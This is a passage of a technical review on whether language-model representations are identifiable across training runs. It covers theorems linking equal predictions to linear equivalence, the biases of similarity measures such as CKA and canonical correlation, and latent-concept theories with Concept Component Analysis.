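On Synth and SUB, the L1 and L2 students also reached a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the KL students did. The KL students therefore had not minimised their own objective as far as possible, and poor optimisation may explain some of their disadvantage. The paper reports no such reversal on CIFAR-100, where the difference in canonical correlation is smaller but still substantial.

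Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models, and they warn that the logits of unlikely classes may contain noise, which a student model would copy. This warning applies strongly to language, because a corpus can leave the logit of a rare word uncertain by several units. Text also doesn't provide a full list of logits, as a teacher model does, so no method of training on text can directly minimise the logit distance to the source.

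### Earlier layers

Both distances concern only the last layer, whereas researchers often study layers in the middle of a network. Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem about these. Let e(x) be a network's vector at some intermediate layer and let h be the rest of the network, so that the output is h(e(x)). If training always leads to the same outputs, then the vectors e(x) from any two training runs match up to a rigid transformation (a rotation, reflection or shift) and an error of at most

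ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model.

Locally, h can stretch or shrink the distance between two vectors by a factor of at most 1 + L. This is called a bi-Lipschitz condition. Two runs with the same outputs satisfy h(e(x)) = h′(e′(x)), so e(x) = h⁻¹(h′(e′(x))). The combined map from e′(x) to e(x) therefore changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². If L is 0, the map preserves distances exactly and must be rigid.

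The error grows quickly as L moves away from 0. The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01, 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 1.7 for L = 1, so a 1 percent distortion already produces a noticeable error.

Nelson and colleagues say the condition is hard to test, but note that many common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. In a language model, however, L may not be small. A middle layer may record whether a text is a diary or a letter, even at a position where this makes no difference to the next token. The later layers then map two quite different vectors to nearly the same output, and a function that shrinks distances that much has a very large L.

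The tolerance ε also does not allow for imperfect prediction, because Nelson and colleagues' definition covers only runs that reach the lowest possible expected loss exactly, and excludes even a run with a loss 0.0001 nats above that minimum. Extending the definition to all runs with nearly minimal loss would require further assumptions to exclude cases like the permuted models of Nielsen and colleagues.

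### Theorems with no approximate version

Like the predictions, the assumed form of the model can be slightly wrong, which statisticians call misspecification. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) examines how misspecification affects theorems about latent variables. In the paper's setting, these hidden variables S produce an observation X = m(S) through an unknown "mixing" function m. Under a typical theorem, if m belongs to a certain class of functions, the distribution of X determines S up to simple changes such as reordering.

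For some classes, such as polynomials, this conclusion no longer holds if the assumption is even slightly false. Under suitable conditions on S, the distribution of X identifies a polynomial mixing function up to simple changes. But other continuous functions can be spurious solutions, which produce the same distribution of X from entirely different latent variables, and polynomials can approximate these solutions as closely as one likes. Exact knowledge of the distribution would rule out the approximating polynomials, but with any margin of error, however small, some may remain candidates. The same argument applies to piecewise linear functions.

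Buchholz and Schölkopf demonstrate the problem with a round, two-dimensional Gaussian cloud of points. Rotating each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre twists the cloud but leaves its distribution unchanged. They approximated this twist with linear pieces, used it as the true mixing function, and trained a neural network that started from the correct solution. Although the data in theory identified the twist up to a linear transformation, the network moved away from it and learned a plain rotation of the data, because its bias toward simple functions outweighed the very weak evidence in the data.

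Other classes of functions do allow an approximate result. If m nearly preserves distances within every small region, a suitable method recovers independent latent variables with a mean correlation of at least 1 − CΘ², where Θ measures how far m is from preserving distances and C does not depend on m. The proof uses a theorem about elastic materials that if every small piece of a body nearly keeps its shape, its overall motion is close to a rotation plus a shift.

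This result applies only to the solution that preserves distances best, which is hard to compute, and it assumes exact knowledge of the distribution of X. Buchholz and Schölkopf explain that this assumption is hard to drop because functions that preserve distances locally can approximate surfaces of almost any shape. With finite or noisy data, the theorem would need further restrictions, such as a penalty on sharp bends. A theorem can therefore be robust to a small error in one premise but not in another, just as the linear identifiability theorem is robust to small errors in the logits but not in KL divergence. Applying an exact theorem to trained models requires a separate proof for each premise that the models meet only approximately.

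## Comparing models across seeds and architectures

The theorems give no useful guarantee for two language models with ordinary losses, so researchers have to measure how similar the models' representations are. The results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Two models that are equivalent under the identifiability theorem can score 1 on one common measure and 0.33 on another.

### What each measure ignores

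To compare two models, researchers usually run both on the same n texts and take one vector per text from a chosen layer of each. Each measure then ignores some differences between the two sets of vectors and penalises the rest.

Nielsen and colleagues use canonical correlation in their bounds. It is unchanged by invertible linear transformations, and the theorem determines the embeddings only up to such a transformation. Linear regression, which predicts one model's vectors from the other's, also allows for any such transformation between the models, but the directions in which the predicted vectors vary most affect its score most.

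Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely two models agree on which texts are similar. For each model, it subtracts the mean vector from every text's vector and makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of texts. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. Rotating a model's vectors leaves its table unchanged, and rescaling them all equally leaves the angle unchanged, but stretching a single direction changes the score.

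A Procrustes fit finds the rotation or reflection that brings one model's vectors closest to the other's, usually after a shift and a uniform rescaling, and measures the remaining error. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of texts in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Mutual nearest neighbours, a cruder measure, finds the k texts with the closest vectors to each text in each model, then averages the share of neighbours that the models have in common.

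Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's vectors. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer, often a single matrix, and measures how well the combined network predicts. At the last layer, this means multiplying the second model's embeddings by a matrix and scoring tokens with the first model's unembeddings. If the models are linearly equivalent, the matrix A from the theorem reproduces the first model's predictions exactly. But stitching detects only errors that change the predictions, so it can succeed even if rare tokens have very different logits.

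| Measure | Differences it ignores | Can linearly equivalent models score badly? |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map | No |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map | No |
| Stitching with a matrix | Any invertible linear map | No |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | Yes |
| Procrustes fit | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | Yes |
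| RSA | Anything that keeps the order of the distances | Yes |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Anything that keeps the lists of neighbours | Yes |

As an example, take a model whose embeddings have 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates with a standard deviation of 1. A second model has the same embeddings, except that one coordinate is ten times as large and the unembeddings compensate, so the two models make identical predictions. In another pair of models, one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and is the same in both, while the other 999 have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated between the models. With unlimited texts, the scores are as follows. (The Procrustes score is the correlation between the two sets of vectors after the best rotation.)

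| Pair of models | Mean canonical correlation | Linear CKA | Procrustes correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical predictions, one coordinate stretched | 1 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| One strong coordinate shared, 999 unrelated | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

A single strong direction can therefore produce a high CKA, and representations that are perfectly linearly equivalent can still have a low one. Canonical correlation has the opposite weakness, because it gives a direction with almost no variation as much weight as the strongest one.

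### Too few texts, too many dimensions

In M dimensions, a linear map can take any M linearly independent vectors to any other M. Canonical correlation therefore finds a perfect match between two unrelated M-dimensional models when it compares them on M + 1 texts or fewer. (Subtracting the mean uses up one text.) More texts weaken this false match only slowly. With n texts, the mean squared canonical correlation is about M/(n − 1), which for 1,000 dimensions is about 0.5 with 2,000 texts and 0.1 with 10,000.

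*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyses a similar bias in CKA. In a finite sample, two unrelated coordinates always have some small accidental correlation. A pair of wide models has millions of pairs of coordinates, and CKA sums their squared covariances, so these accidental correlations add up instead of cancelling. For two unrelated clouds of n random points that vary equally in d directions, the expected score is about d/(n + d). The paper uses 1,024 samples and models whose widths range from 0.19 to 8 times that number. With d equal to the width, the formula gives 0.16 and 0.89 at those extremes. Real embeddings vary mostly in fewer directions, so their bias is smaller, but it still grows with width and can make larger models look more alike merely because of their size.

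This hardly affects mutual nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models of any width share, on average, a fraction k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours among n samples, which is about 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,024.

Searching through layers adds a second bias. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 128 layers each have 16,384 pairs, and the highest of that many chance scores is well above the average. Deeper models have more pairs and also tend to be wider, so the two biases add up.

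Gröger and colleagues correct both with a permutation test. They shuffle one model's texts, so each vector is paired with a vector for the wrong text, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After 200 shuffles, they take the score τ that only 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. If the best raw score is 0.60 and τ is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20. In their simulations, unrelated representations then score zero regardless of width and depth.

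The correction removes only similarity that would arise between unrelated vectors. If two models had nothing in common except that both represented the length of a text, shuffling would destroy that match too, so the corrected score would be above zero.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

The theorem's premises are most nearly true when training runs share an architecture, a corpus and a tokenizer. Roeder and colleagues (2021) measured canonical correlations between separately trained networks on simulated and real data, and interpreted the results as support for their theorem.

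Nelson and colleagues compared two runs of Pythia-160M, which has 768-dimensional embeddings, in more detail. They fitted three kinds of map from one run's last-layer vectors to the other's. The first only reorders the coordinates and flips their signs, the second allows any rotation and a uniform rescaling, and the third is an arbitrary matrix. Their score is the average distance between a vector and its mapped counterpart, divided by the largest distance between any two vectors. The table gives their results for the Pythia runs, for two pairs of masked autoencoders (image networks that learn to fill in hidden patches), and for two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18.

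| Models | Reordering | Rotation | Any matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the Pythia runs "excellent". An average error of 13 percent of the largest distance sounds small, but the largest distance is a generous yardstick, because a few outlying vectors are enough to make it large. A better comparison is a map that ignores the other run and always predicts the average vector. Its error is roughly the typical distance between two vectors divided by √2. How good 0.131 is therefore depends on how the typical distance compares with the largest:

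| Typical distance as a share of the largest | Error of always predicting the average | Share of variance the linear map explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 86 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 62 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 14 percent |

Only the first of these could be called "excellent", and even that would leave a seventh of the variance unexplained. Nelson and colleagues report only the error relative to the largest distance, so we can't tell from their figures which of the three cases applies. They also calculated all their statistics in-sample, on text from the models' training data. A matrix with 768² (about 590,000) adjustable entries can fit some accidental features of the sample, which would make the linear error smaller than it would be on new text.

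The pattern across the three maps also fits the theorem rather poorly. The theorem allows any stretching between two models, so if it explained the match, a rotation might leave a large error that a general matrix would remove. In the Pythia runs, the rotation accounts for most of the improvement, reducing the error from 0.219 to 0.150, and a general matrix adds little. The runs apparently share some distances and angles, which equal predictions would not guarantee. They also differ in ways that no matrix can correct, which equal predictions would rule out. In the masked autoencoders, however, a general matrix removes more than half of the error that remains after the rotation.

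Nelson and colleagues also tried to match individual coordinates without pairing up the texts. They applied independent component analysis to each run separately. This method looks for axes along which the values are as statistically independent as possible. It reduced the Pythia error from 0.219 to 0.202, a quarter of the reduction the rotation achieved. In the other models, it achieved between 38 and 59 percent of the rotation's reduction.

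Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) produced a much larger set of runs in *PolyPythias*. They trained 45 new Pythia models, bringing the total to ten runs for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the training text, so the runs can't show which of the two matters more, but they show how much the final models vary.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven linguistic tasks, such as finding parts of speech and recognising names, on the vectors from each run. Probe accuracy varied little between seeds of the same size. They conclude that token representations "remain similar across seeds", but because they trained a new probe for every run, equal accuracy shows only that the information is equally easy to extract, possibly from quite different vectors. They measured the angles between probes only for successive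 checkpoints of the same run, where the angle fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training.

The runs differed more in their answers to questions than in their probe accuracies. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, the agreement between runs was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If four options were equally popular, two runs with that level of agreement would give the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions. So runs with nearly equal accuracy often got different questions right.

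In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, the loss rose abruptly during training and the final accuracy was unusually low. Their weight statistics began to differ from those of the other runs long before their accuracy did. Kishino and colleagues found that the predictions of these two runs were also much further from the rest. They left both runs out of their average divergence between seeds, so that average describes only runs that trained smoothly.

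### Different architectures and the Platonic hypothesis

The theorem allows two models to have different architectures, but they must share a vocabulary and have the same embedding dimension. Most comparisons between model families don't meet these requirements.

The best-known claim about such comparisons is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. As evidence, they reported that similarity scores between language models and image models rose with the models' capability.

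Gröger and colleagues repeated this analysis with their correction on 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 images with accompanying text. Across these pairs, the correction reduced the correlation between the language model's capability and CKA from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes fit, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall shape of the space, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They describe the global trend as having largely disappeared. The remaining CKA correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but they find no systematic increase with model size in the corrected CKA scores.

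*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion compares measures that differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours looks at small neighbourhoods and ignores the size of distances, while CKA looks at the whole space and depends on the size of distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores the size of distances. For each model, it connects all the samples into a single network with the smallest possible total length of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. After correction, this score also rose with capability. The decisive difference between the measures is therefore whether they compare which samples are related or how far apart the samples are, rather than whether they look at local or global structure.

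To test agreement on distances, You and colleagues gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that shrinks as the two models' distances diverge. As they made the test stricter, the similarity scores fell and the upward trend with capability flattened. Some of this is unavoidable, because at their middle setting a 5 percent difference between two distances already reduces the weight to less than 0.01, so two models that agreed almost perfectly would score close to zero. Separate evidence that models disagree about local distances comes from Gröger and colleagues, who found that a version of CKA that counts only nearby samples shows no similarity after correction.

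We can't learn much about the identifiability theorem from either result. The theorem doesn't apply to an image model, because an image model doesn't predict tokens. Even where the theorem applies, its conclusion allows stretching, which can change both distances and neighbours. Two language models whose representations have the same neighbours but different distances may or may not be linearly equivalent.

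Comparisons among language models seem at first to give a different result. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) applied RSA to the penultimate layers of 16 models, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. On ordinary web text, the rank correlation between two models' distances was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 over the closest neighbours.

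Wu and Khosla find that models agree more globally than locally, whereas Gröger and colleagues find that local agreement is more robust. Wu and Khosla explain that they examined how well a given pair of models agrees at different scales, while Gröger and colleagues tested whether agreement increases with capability. A pair can agree more globally than locally even if only its local agreement grows as models improve.

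The correlation of 0.10 is also well above chance, because the way pairs are selected biases it downward. Wu and Khosla keep a pair of sentences if the two sentences are close neighbours in either model. If two models' distances were unrelated, the selected pairs would mostly be close in one model and at a random distance in the other, and the correlation would be about −0.6 instead of 0. A second version of the test includes all pairs, with weights that decrease smoothly with the distance in each model. This version doesn't have the bias, and it also shows that the models agree less on close neighbours than overall.

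Both studies average a language model's vectors over all the tokens of a text. A linear relation between two models' vectors would still hold after averaging, because multiplying an average by a matrix gives the same result as averaging the products. But averaging also smooths out differences between the models at individual tokens, and the theorem's premise concerns those differences.

Picozzi compared representations and predictions in the same set of models, in a single-author preprint. The ten models had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and included transformers and two other kinds of architecture. For each model he calculated the distances between its next-token distributions for all pairs of contexts, and then the distances between its internal vectors for the same pairs. As in RSA, he used the rank correlation between two models' distances as the measure of agreement:

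| Distances between | Mean rank agreement |
|---|---|
| Next-token distributions | 0.88 |
| Vectors in a middle layer | 0.62 |
| Vectors in the last layer | 0.61 |

In all 29 pairs of models from different families and with different tokenizers, the output distances agreed better than the distances in either layer. To check whether the agreement on outputs came from superficial features of the texts, Picozzi removed the effect of spelling, or of the best predictor based on short word sequences in a corpus, and at least 98 percent of the agreement remained. When Picozzi converted every model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, so that all models used the same set of outcomes, the agreement was 0.91.

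The agreement of 0.61 in the last layer is close to Wu and Khosla's 0.53, although the two studies used different models and texts. Neither figure estimates linear equivalence. Picozzi shows that randomly stretching a model's internal coordinates, while adjusting the later computation to keep its predictions the same, steadily reduces the agreement between activations without changing the agreement between outputs. Two linearly equivalent models could therefore score well below 0.61. Finding out how much of the gap between 0.88 and 0.61 is due to stretching would require repeating the last-layer comparison with a measure that ignores stretching, such as canonical correlation, and using far more texts than dimensions.

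Whether architecture appears to matter can depend on the similarity measure. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), CKA was consistently higher among three models that read text from left to right than between any of them and the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. Mutual nearest neighbours showed no such division. With only four models, it's hard to say whether the CKA gap is due to architecture or to something else about FLAN-T5, such as its training data.

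### Where the similarity comes from

Two models' last layers could match well up to a matrix even if their predictions differ substantially, so a close match doesn't show that the theorem's assumptions are nearly true. The theorem derives linear equivalence from equal predictions, but other things can also make representations similar. The models may have learned from the same text, share an architecture, or have acquired the same simple features early in training.

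A bad match in a middle layer doesn't contradict a theorem about the last layer. Even a bad match in the last layer wouldn't contradict it if the models made different predictions.

The simplest way to isolate the effect of architecture is to compare networks before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612. Part of the higher figure could be bias from having too few texts, but some of it is probably a real effect of the architecture. Two texts that share many words will tend to have similar vectors in any transformer, trained or not, so the broad pattern of similarities would be alike in all of them. If so, training makes the models less similar on this measure, and a CKA of 0.6 between trained models is no evidence that they have learned the same things.

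Other measures give random networks a low score. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares displacements, the differences between representations, and finds almost no similarity between networks with random weights, so the similarity it reports for trained models must come from training. A comparison without an untrained baseline can't distinguish learned similarity from similarity due to the architecture.

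Shared data is harder to rule out. The same paper acknowledges that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo models are all trained on overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia, and that complete independence is unattainable at this scale. It uses "independently trained" to mean that the models have different architectures and training procedures, but not necessarily different text. The overlap is no problem for the theorem, but it matters for the Platonic hypothesis, because models trained on the same text could have similar representations due to that text rather than to the reality it describes.

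Comparing language models with image models reduces the overlap in training data, though captions and web pages still connect the two. Picozzi compared the average distances in two language models with those in an image model trained without any text. The rank agreement was 0.39, and 84 percent of it remained after he controlled for how often the words occur together in text. This suggests that some of the structure comes from the things the words refer to, but the correlation is modest and falls far short of establishing a shared linear space.

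Controlled training runs are more informative because they change one factor at a time. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on how training data affects the way models represent numbers. These experiments used the same 300-million-parameter transformer and the same optimiser, and changed only the training text. One version replaced every number in the text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs overall, which removed any connection between a number and its context. The embeddings of the number tokens still had almost the same periodic patterns as after training on the original text, but a probe was less able to read information about the numbers from them.

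Comparing only the periodic patterns would have made these models look almost identical, although one of them had seen no meaningful use of numbers. Token frequencies were enough to produce the patterns, and any two English corpora have similar token frequencies. Early training could plausibly have a lasting effect through these frequencies too, because models learn them first. If frequency remains a strong direction in the embeddings, it could raise the CKA between two models by itself, like the one shared coordinate in the example at the start of the section.

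In Picozzi's experiments with synthetic languages, changing the language altered the geometry of a model's outputs, but changing the architecture hardly did. This result is about predictions, so a model's internal vectors could still depend on its architecture.

Wu and Khosla's data also suggest that the regularities of language help make models agree. Agreement between models fell when Wu and Khosla replaced sentences with shuffled lists of words, or with grammatical sentences made with nonsense words. If architecture alone made the models similar, we would expect them to be about as similar on nonsense. Agreement was also lower, at 0.33 compared with 0.48, among sentences that shared a grammatical form but used different words. Among paraphrases of the same sentence it was 0.50, so the models agreed about more than broad differences in topic.

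None of these experiments directly tests whether the identifiability theorem explains the similarity. A direct test would need training runs that share a tokenizer and dimension but differ in architecture or amount of data. For each pair of models, one would measure the logit distance, and the canonical correlation on texts not used for the fit. If the theorem explains the similarity, pairs with a small logit distance should have a high canonical correlation whatever their architecture. The correlation should instead depend on architecture, even between pairs with equal logit distances, if architecture is the explanation.

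### Whether similarity rises as loss falls

If better prediction drives models towards the same representations, similarity should increase as the loss decreases. There is some evidence of this across finished models. Gröger and colleagues found that scores for shared neighbours rise with the language model's performance, even after correction. They found the same trend between language models and video models, if the video models were large enough. But better language models usually also have more parameters and more training data, so this trend doesn't show that the lower loss is responsible.

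Within a training run, the relation is less regular. In the Pythia runs that Fehlauer and colleagues followed, predictions moved apart for a time while losses fell. The runs' choices between grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence showed a similar pattern. Fehlauer and colleagues also looked at MultiBERTs, models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The earliest MultiBERTs checkpoints are missing, but the later ones again show divergence followed by slow convergence.

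PolyPythias has a similar result for answers to questions. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000, even though accuracy generally improved. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak is an artefact, because all the runs begin by choosing the same wrong default answer.

These studies followed the models' outputs. Nelson and colleagues compared internal vectors, using small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They trained pairs of autoencoders to compress images of handwritten digits to two numbers each, and varied how strongly the networks could bend and stretch the space. Networks that could stretch it more had lower reconstruction error, but their representations matched less well between runs. The most restricted networks,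 which were completely linear, had the highest reconstruction error and the closest match between runs.

The result for autoencoders with two-dimensional representations shows that a lower loss can come from additional flexibility, which gives separate runs more ways to differ. Language models are very different from these autoencoders, so the result doesn't show that language models' representations diverge as they improve. As language models get larger, their predictions agree more closely, but they also have more freedom in how they compute those predictions. Whether their last layers become more similar depends on which effect is stronger.

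## Recovering the latent variables behind text

Structural identifiability means recovering the latent variables behind the data, which requires an assumption about how text is generated. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) make such an assumption for language models in *I Predict Therefore I Am* and derive what the last layer of an optimal predictor would contain.

### A theorem about hidden concepts

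In this theory, a set of concepts lies behind every text. Each concept is a variable with a finite number of values, such as a topic (sport, politics or technology) or a tense, and the concepts may depend on one another in any way. Let a configuration c be one setting of all the concepts together. The configuration generates both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), with the sum over all configurations.

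For someone who knew the configuration, reading the context would not improve the prediction of the next token. An ideal predictor works out how probable each configuration is, given the context, and averages over them:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x).

The probabilities p(c | x) are the posterior over configurations. According to the theorem, an optimal model's embedding is approximately a linear mixture of their logarithms:

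f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b,

where the square brackets stand for the list of log-posteriors of all configurations, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. For every configuration that is possible given x and y,

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

The left side is the same for every c, so the right side can be averaged over configurations with any weights. Liu and colleagues use the weights p(c | y), which describe how often each configuration lies behind the token y. They then set the model's probabilities equal to the source's and subtract the equation for a pivot token y₀:

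f(x)·g₀(y) = Σ [p(c | y) − p(c | y₀)] log p(c | x) + (b_y − b_y₀) − (h_y − h_y₀).

Here b_y is the weighted average of log p(y | c), which does not depend on the context, and h_y is the weighted average of log p(c | x, y), which does. From here the proof is the same as for linear identifiability, and inverting L gives

f(x) = A [log p(c | x)] + b − L⁻ᵀ h(x),

where h(x) lists the differences h_y − h_y₀. This equation is exact if the source has the assumed form, the model matches it perfectly and no logarithm is infinite. The approximate formula leaves out the last term.

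### Where "approximately" enters

Liu and colleagues give three conditions for leaving out h(x). First, the context and the next token together must almost determine the configuration, so that its most probable value has probability 1 − ε with ε close to zero. Second, the M + 1 tokens in the proof must have nearly the same p(c | y). The total variation (TV) distance between two of these distributions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences, must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. Third, for every configuration, log p(c | x, y) may differ between these tokens by at most some δ, which must also approach zero. The error in each pivoted logit is then at most about 2 · TV · |log ε| + δ.

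Suppose the only concept is the time of day, and morning and evening are equally common. The next token is "coffee" with probability 0.8 in the morning and 0.2 in the evening, and otherwise it is "tea". A one-dimensional model with unembeddings of 1 for "coffee" and 0 for "tea" has the log-odds of "coffee" as its embedding. With these numbers, the theorem gives a mixture equal to 0.6 times the log-odds of morning.

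| Probability of morning, given the context | Probability of "coffee" | Exact embedding | Linear mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 1.35 | 2.76 |
| 0.999 | 0.7994 | 1.38 | 4.14 |

The approximation gets worse as the context becomes more informative. Even when it is certainly morning, "coffee" has a probability of only 0.8, so the embedding cannot exceed ln 4 (about 1.39), while the log-odds of morning can grow without limit. The example violates the second condition because the TV distance between the two tokens is 0.6 regardless of how informative the context is.

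Tokens that meet the condition hardly depend on the concept. If "coffee" has a probability of 0.51 in the morning and 0.49 in the evening, the TV distance is 0.02. When morning has a probability of 0.99, the embedding is 0.039 and the mixture is 0.092. The mixture is still more than twice the embedding, and the error is now only about 0.05 because the embedding itself hardly varies any more.

The third condition leads to the same problem in general. By Bayes' rule,

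log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x, y₀) = log( p(y | c)/p(y₀ | c) ) − f(x)·g₀(y).

The first term on the right is the same in every context, so if the whole expression stays within δ of zero, the pivoted logit always lies within δ of a fixed number. A model with a constant pivoted logit would then be at least as accurate as the theorem guarantees for the linear mixture, since the theorem's error bound already includes δ. A useful theorem about concepts would have to bound the error relative to how much the logits vary.

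Liu and colleagues also state an exact version for ε = 0, which holds if each token can come from only one configuration, but not in general. They argue that the true configuration then has a posterior of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the remainder vanishes. But h_y averages over every configuration that can produce the token y, and all the others have a posterior of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. If people drank only coffee in the morning and only tea in the evening, the exact version would hold and the embedding would equal the log-odds of morning, but the concept would then be equivalent to the next token.

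None of this has anything to do with imperfect training. The remainder comes from the source, so it would be there in a perfect predictor, and further training wouldn't reduce it. Training error adds another term. If the model's pivoted logits differ from the source's by e(x), then

f(x) = A [log p(c | x)] + b − L⁻ᵀ h(x) + L⁻ᵀ e(x).

Suppose that when morning has a probability of 0.99, a trained model gives "coffee" 0.75 instead of 0.794. Its embedding is 1.10, which is the sum of the mixture (2.76), the remainder (−1.41) and the training error (−0.25). The training error adds only 0.005 nats to the loss in that context. Clearer clues in the text wouldn't remove this error, and it could be much larger at the same loss if the vocabulary had more unlikely tokens.

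### Which latent variables the theorem is about

The assumption that context and next token are independent given the concepts is stronger than it looks, and human-interpretable concepts alone would not satisfy it for ordinary text. If a novel calls a character Marguerite, the next mention of her depends on that name. The configuration of concepts must therefore include the name, along with every phone number, quotation and spelling that the text might repeat. Including the whole context in the configuration always satisfies the assumption, but then the latent variables explain nothing.

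The probabilities of the next token also don't determine which latent variables produced them. In a second account of the drinks, "coffee" has a probability of 0.9 in one hidden state and 0.1 in the other. When the first account gives morning a probability of 0.99, the second gives the corresponding state a probability of about 0.87, and both predict "coffee" with a probability of 0.794. The second can match the first in every other context too, so training on pairs of contexts and next tokens could never favour either account. Requiring a small ε would rule out some accounts, and longer continuations would rule out others, but the theorem starts from a given account and doesn't prove that it is the only one.

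The number of configurations is another obstacle to recovering the posterior. Twenty binary concepts have 2²⁰ configurations, about a million. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions can contain at most 1,000 different mixtures of their log-posteriors, so even someone who knew A exactly could not recover all the log-posteriors from the embedding.

The softmax bottleneck may also prevent the model from matching the source. With one two-valued concept and 50,000 tokens, each token's log-probability can follow a differently shaped curve as the probability of one value goes from 0 to 1. If the ratio between a token's probabilities under the two values is different for every token, the model needs 49,999 dimensions to match the source exactly in all contexts. Far fewer may give a good approximation because the curves are smooth, but the derivation assumes an exact match.

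### From configurations to separate concepts

A follow-up by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Concept Component Analysis*, replaces the joint posterior with the posteriors of the individual concepts:

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b,

where z₁ to z_ℓ are the concepts and each entry lists the log-probabilities of all the values of one concept. Twenty two-valued concepts now require 40 numbers instead of a million. The change matters for interpretation, because the probability of one concept is a sum over many configurations, and a linear operation on the logarithms of their probabilities can't generally compute it.

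The new theorem keeps the diversity condition and a version of the TV condition. It also requires the entropy of the concepts given the context, H(z | x), to approach zero, so that the context alone almost determines every concept. This is demanding for real text. For example, the opening of a letter may not show whether it is a complaint.

The proof uses the low entropy to separate the concepts. If the context almost determines all of them, they can depend on each other only slightly, and the KL divergence from the joint posterior to the product of the separate posteriors approaches zero. But the formula contains logarithms, which can be far apart even when the KL divergence is small, as with next-token distributions. Suppose that after some context, a text has a 0.001 probability of being both legal and formal and a 0.999 probability of being neither. The product of the separate probabilities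 for "legal and formal" is one in a million. The KL divergence is only 0.008 nats, but the logarithm for this configuration is wrong by 6.9. If the probability of 0.001 shrinks further, the divergence approaches zero and the error in the logarithm grows.

With only one concept, the old and new formulas are the same, so the coffee and tea example also applies to the new formula.

The 2026 paper uses the theorem to design Concept Component Analysis (ConCA), a method for finding concepts. Researchers often do this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. ConCA also reconstructs the vectors linearly, but its features are meant to be log-posteriors. A concept that is certainly present has a log-posterior of 0, so ConCA applies the sparsity penalty after an approximate exponential, which turns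 the features into something like probabilities. It also omits the usual nonlinear activation in the encoder and adds normalisation to limit overfitting.

Liu and colleagues trained ConCA on the last layers of Pythia, Gemma and Qwen models, using 200 million tokens of text. For each of 27 concepts, they trained a linear probe and measured how well its output correlated with a matching ConCA feature. The mean correlations were about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for three kinds of sparse autoencoder. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, ConCA features often did better than autoencoder features, but the differences weren't statistically significant. On eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data, ConCA features did better in nearly every case.

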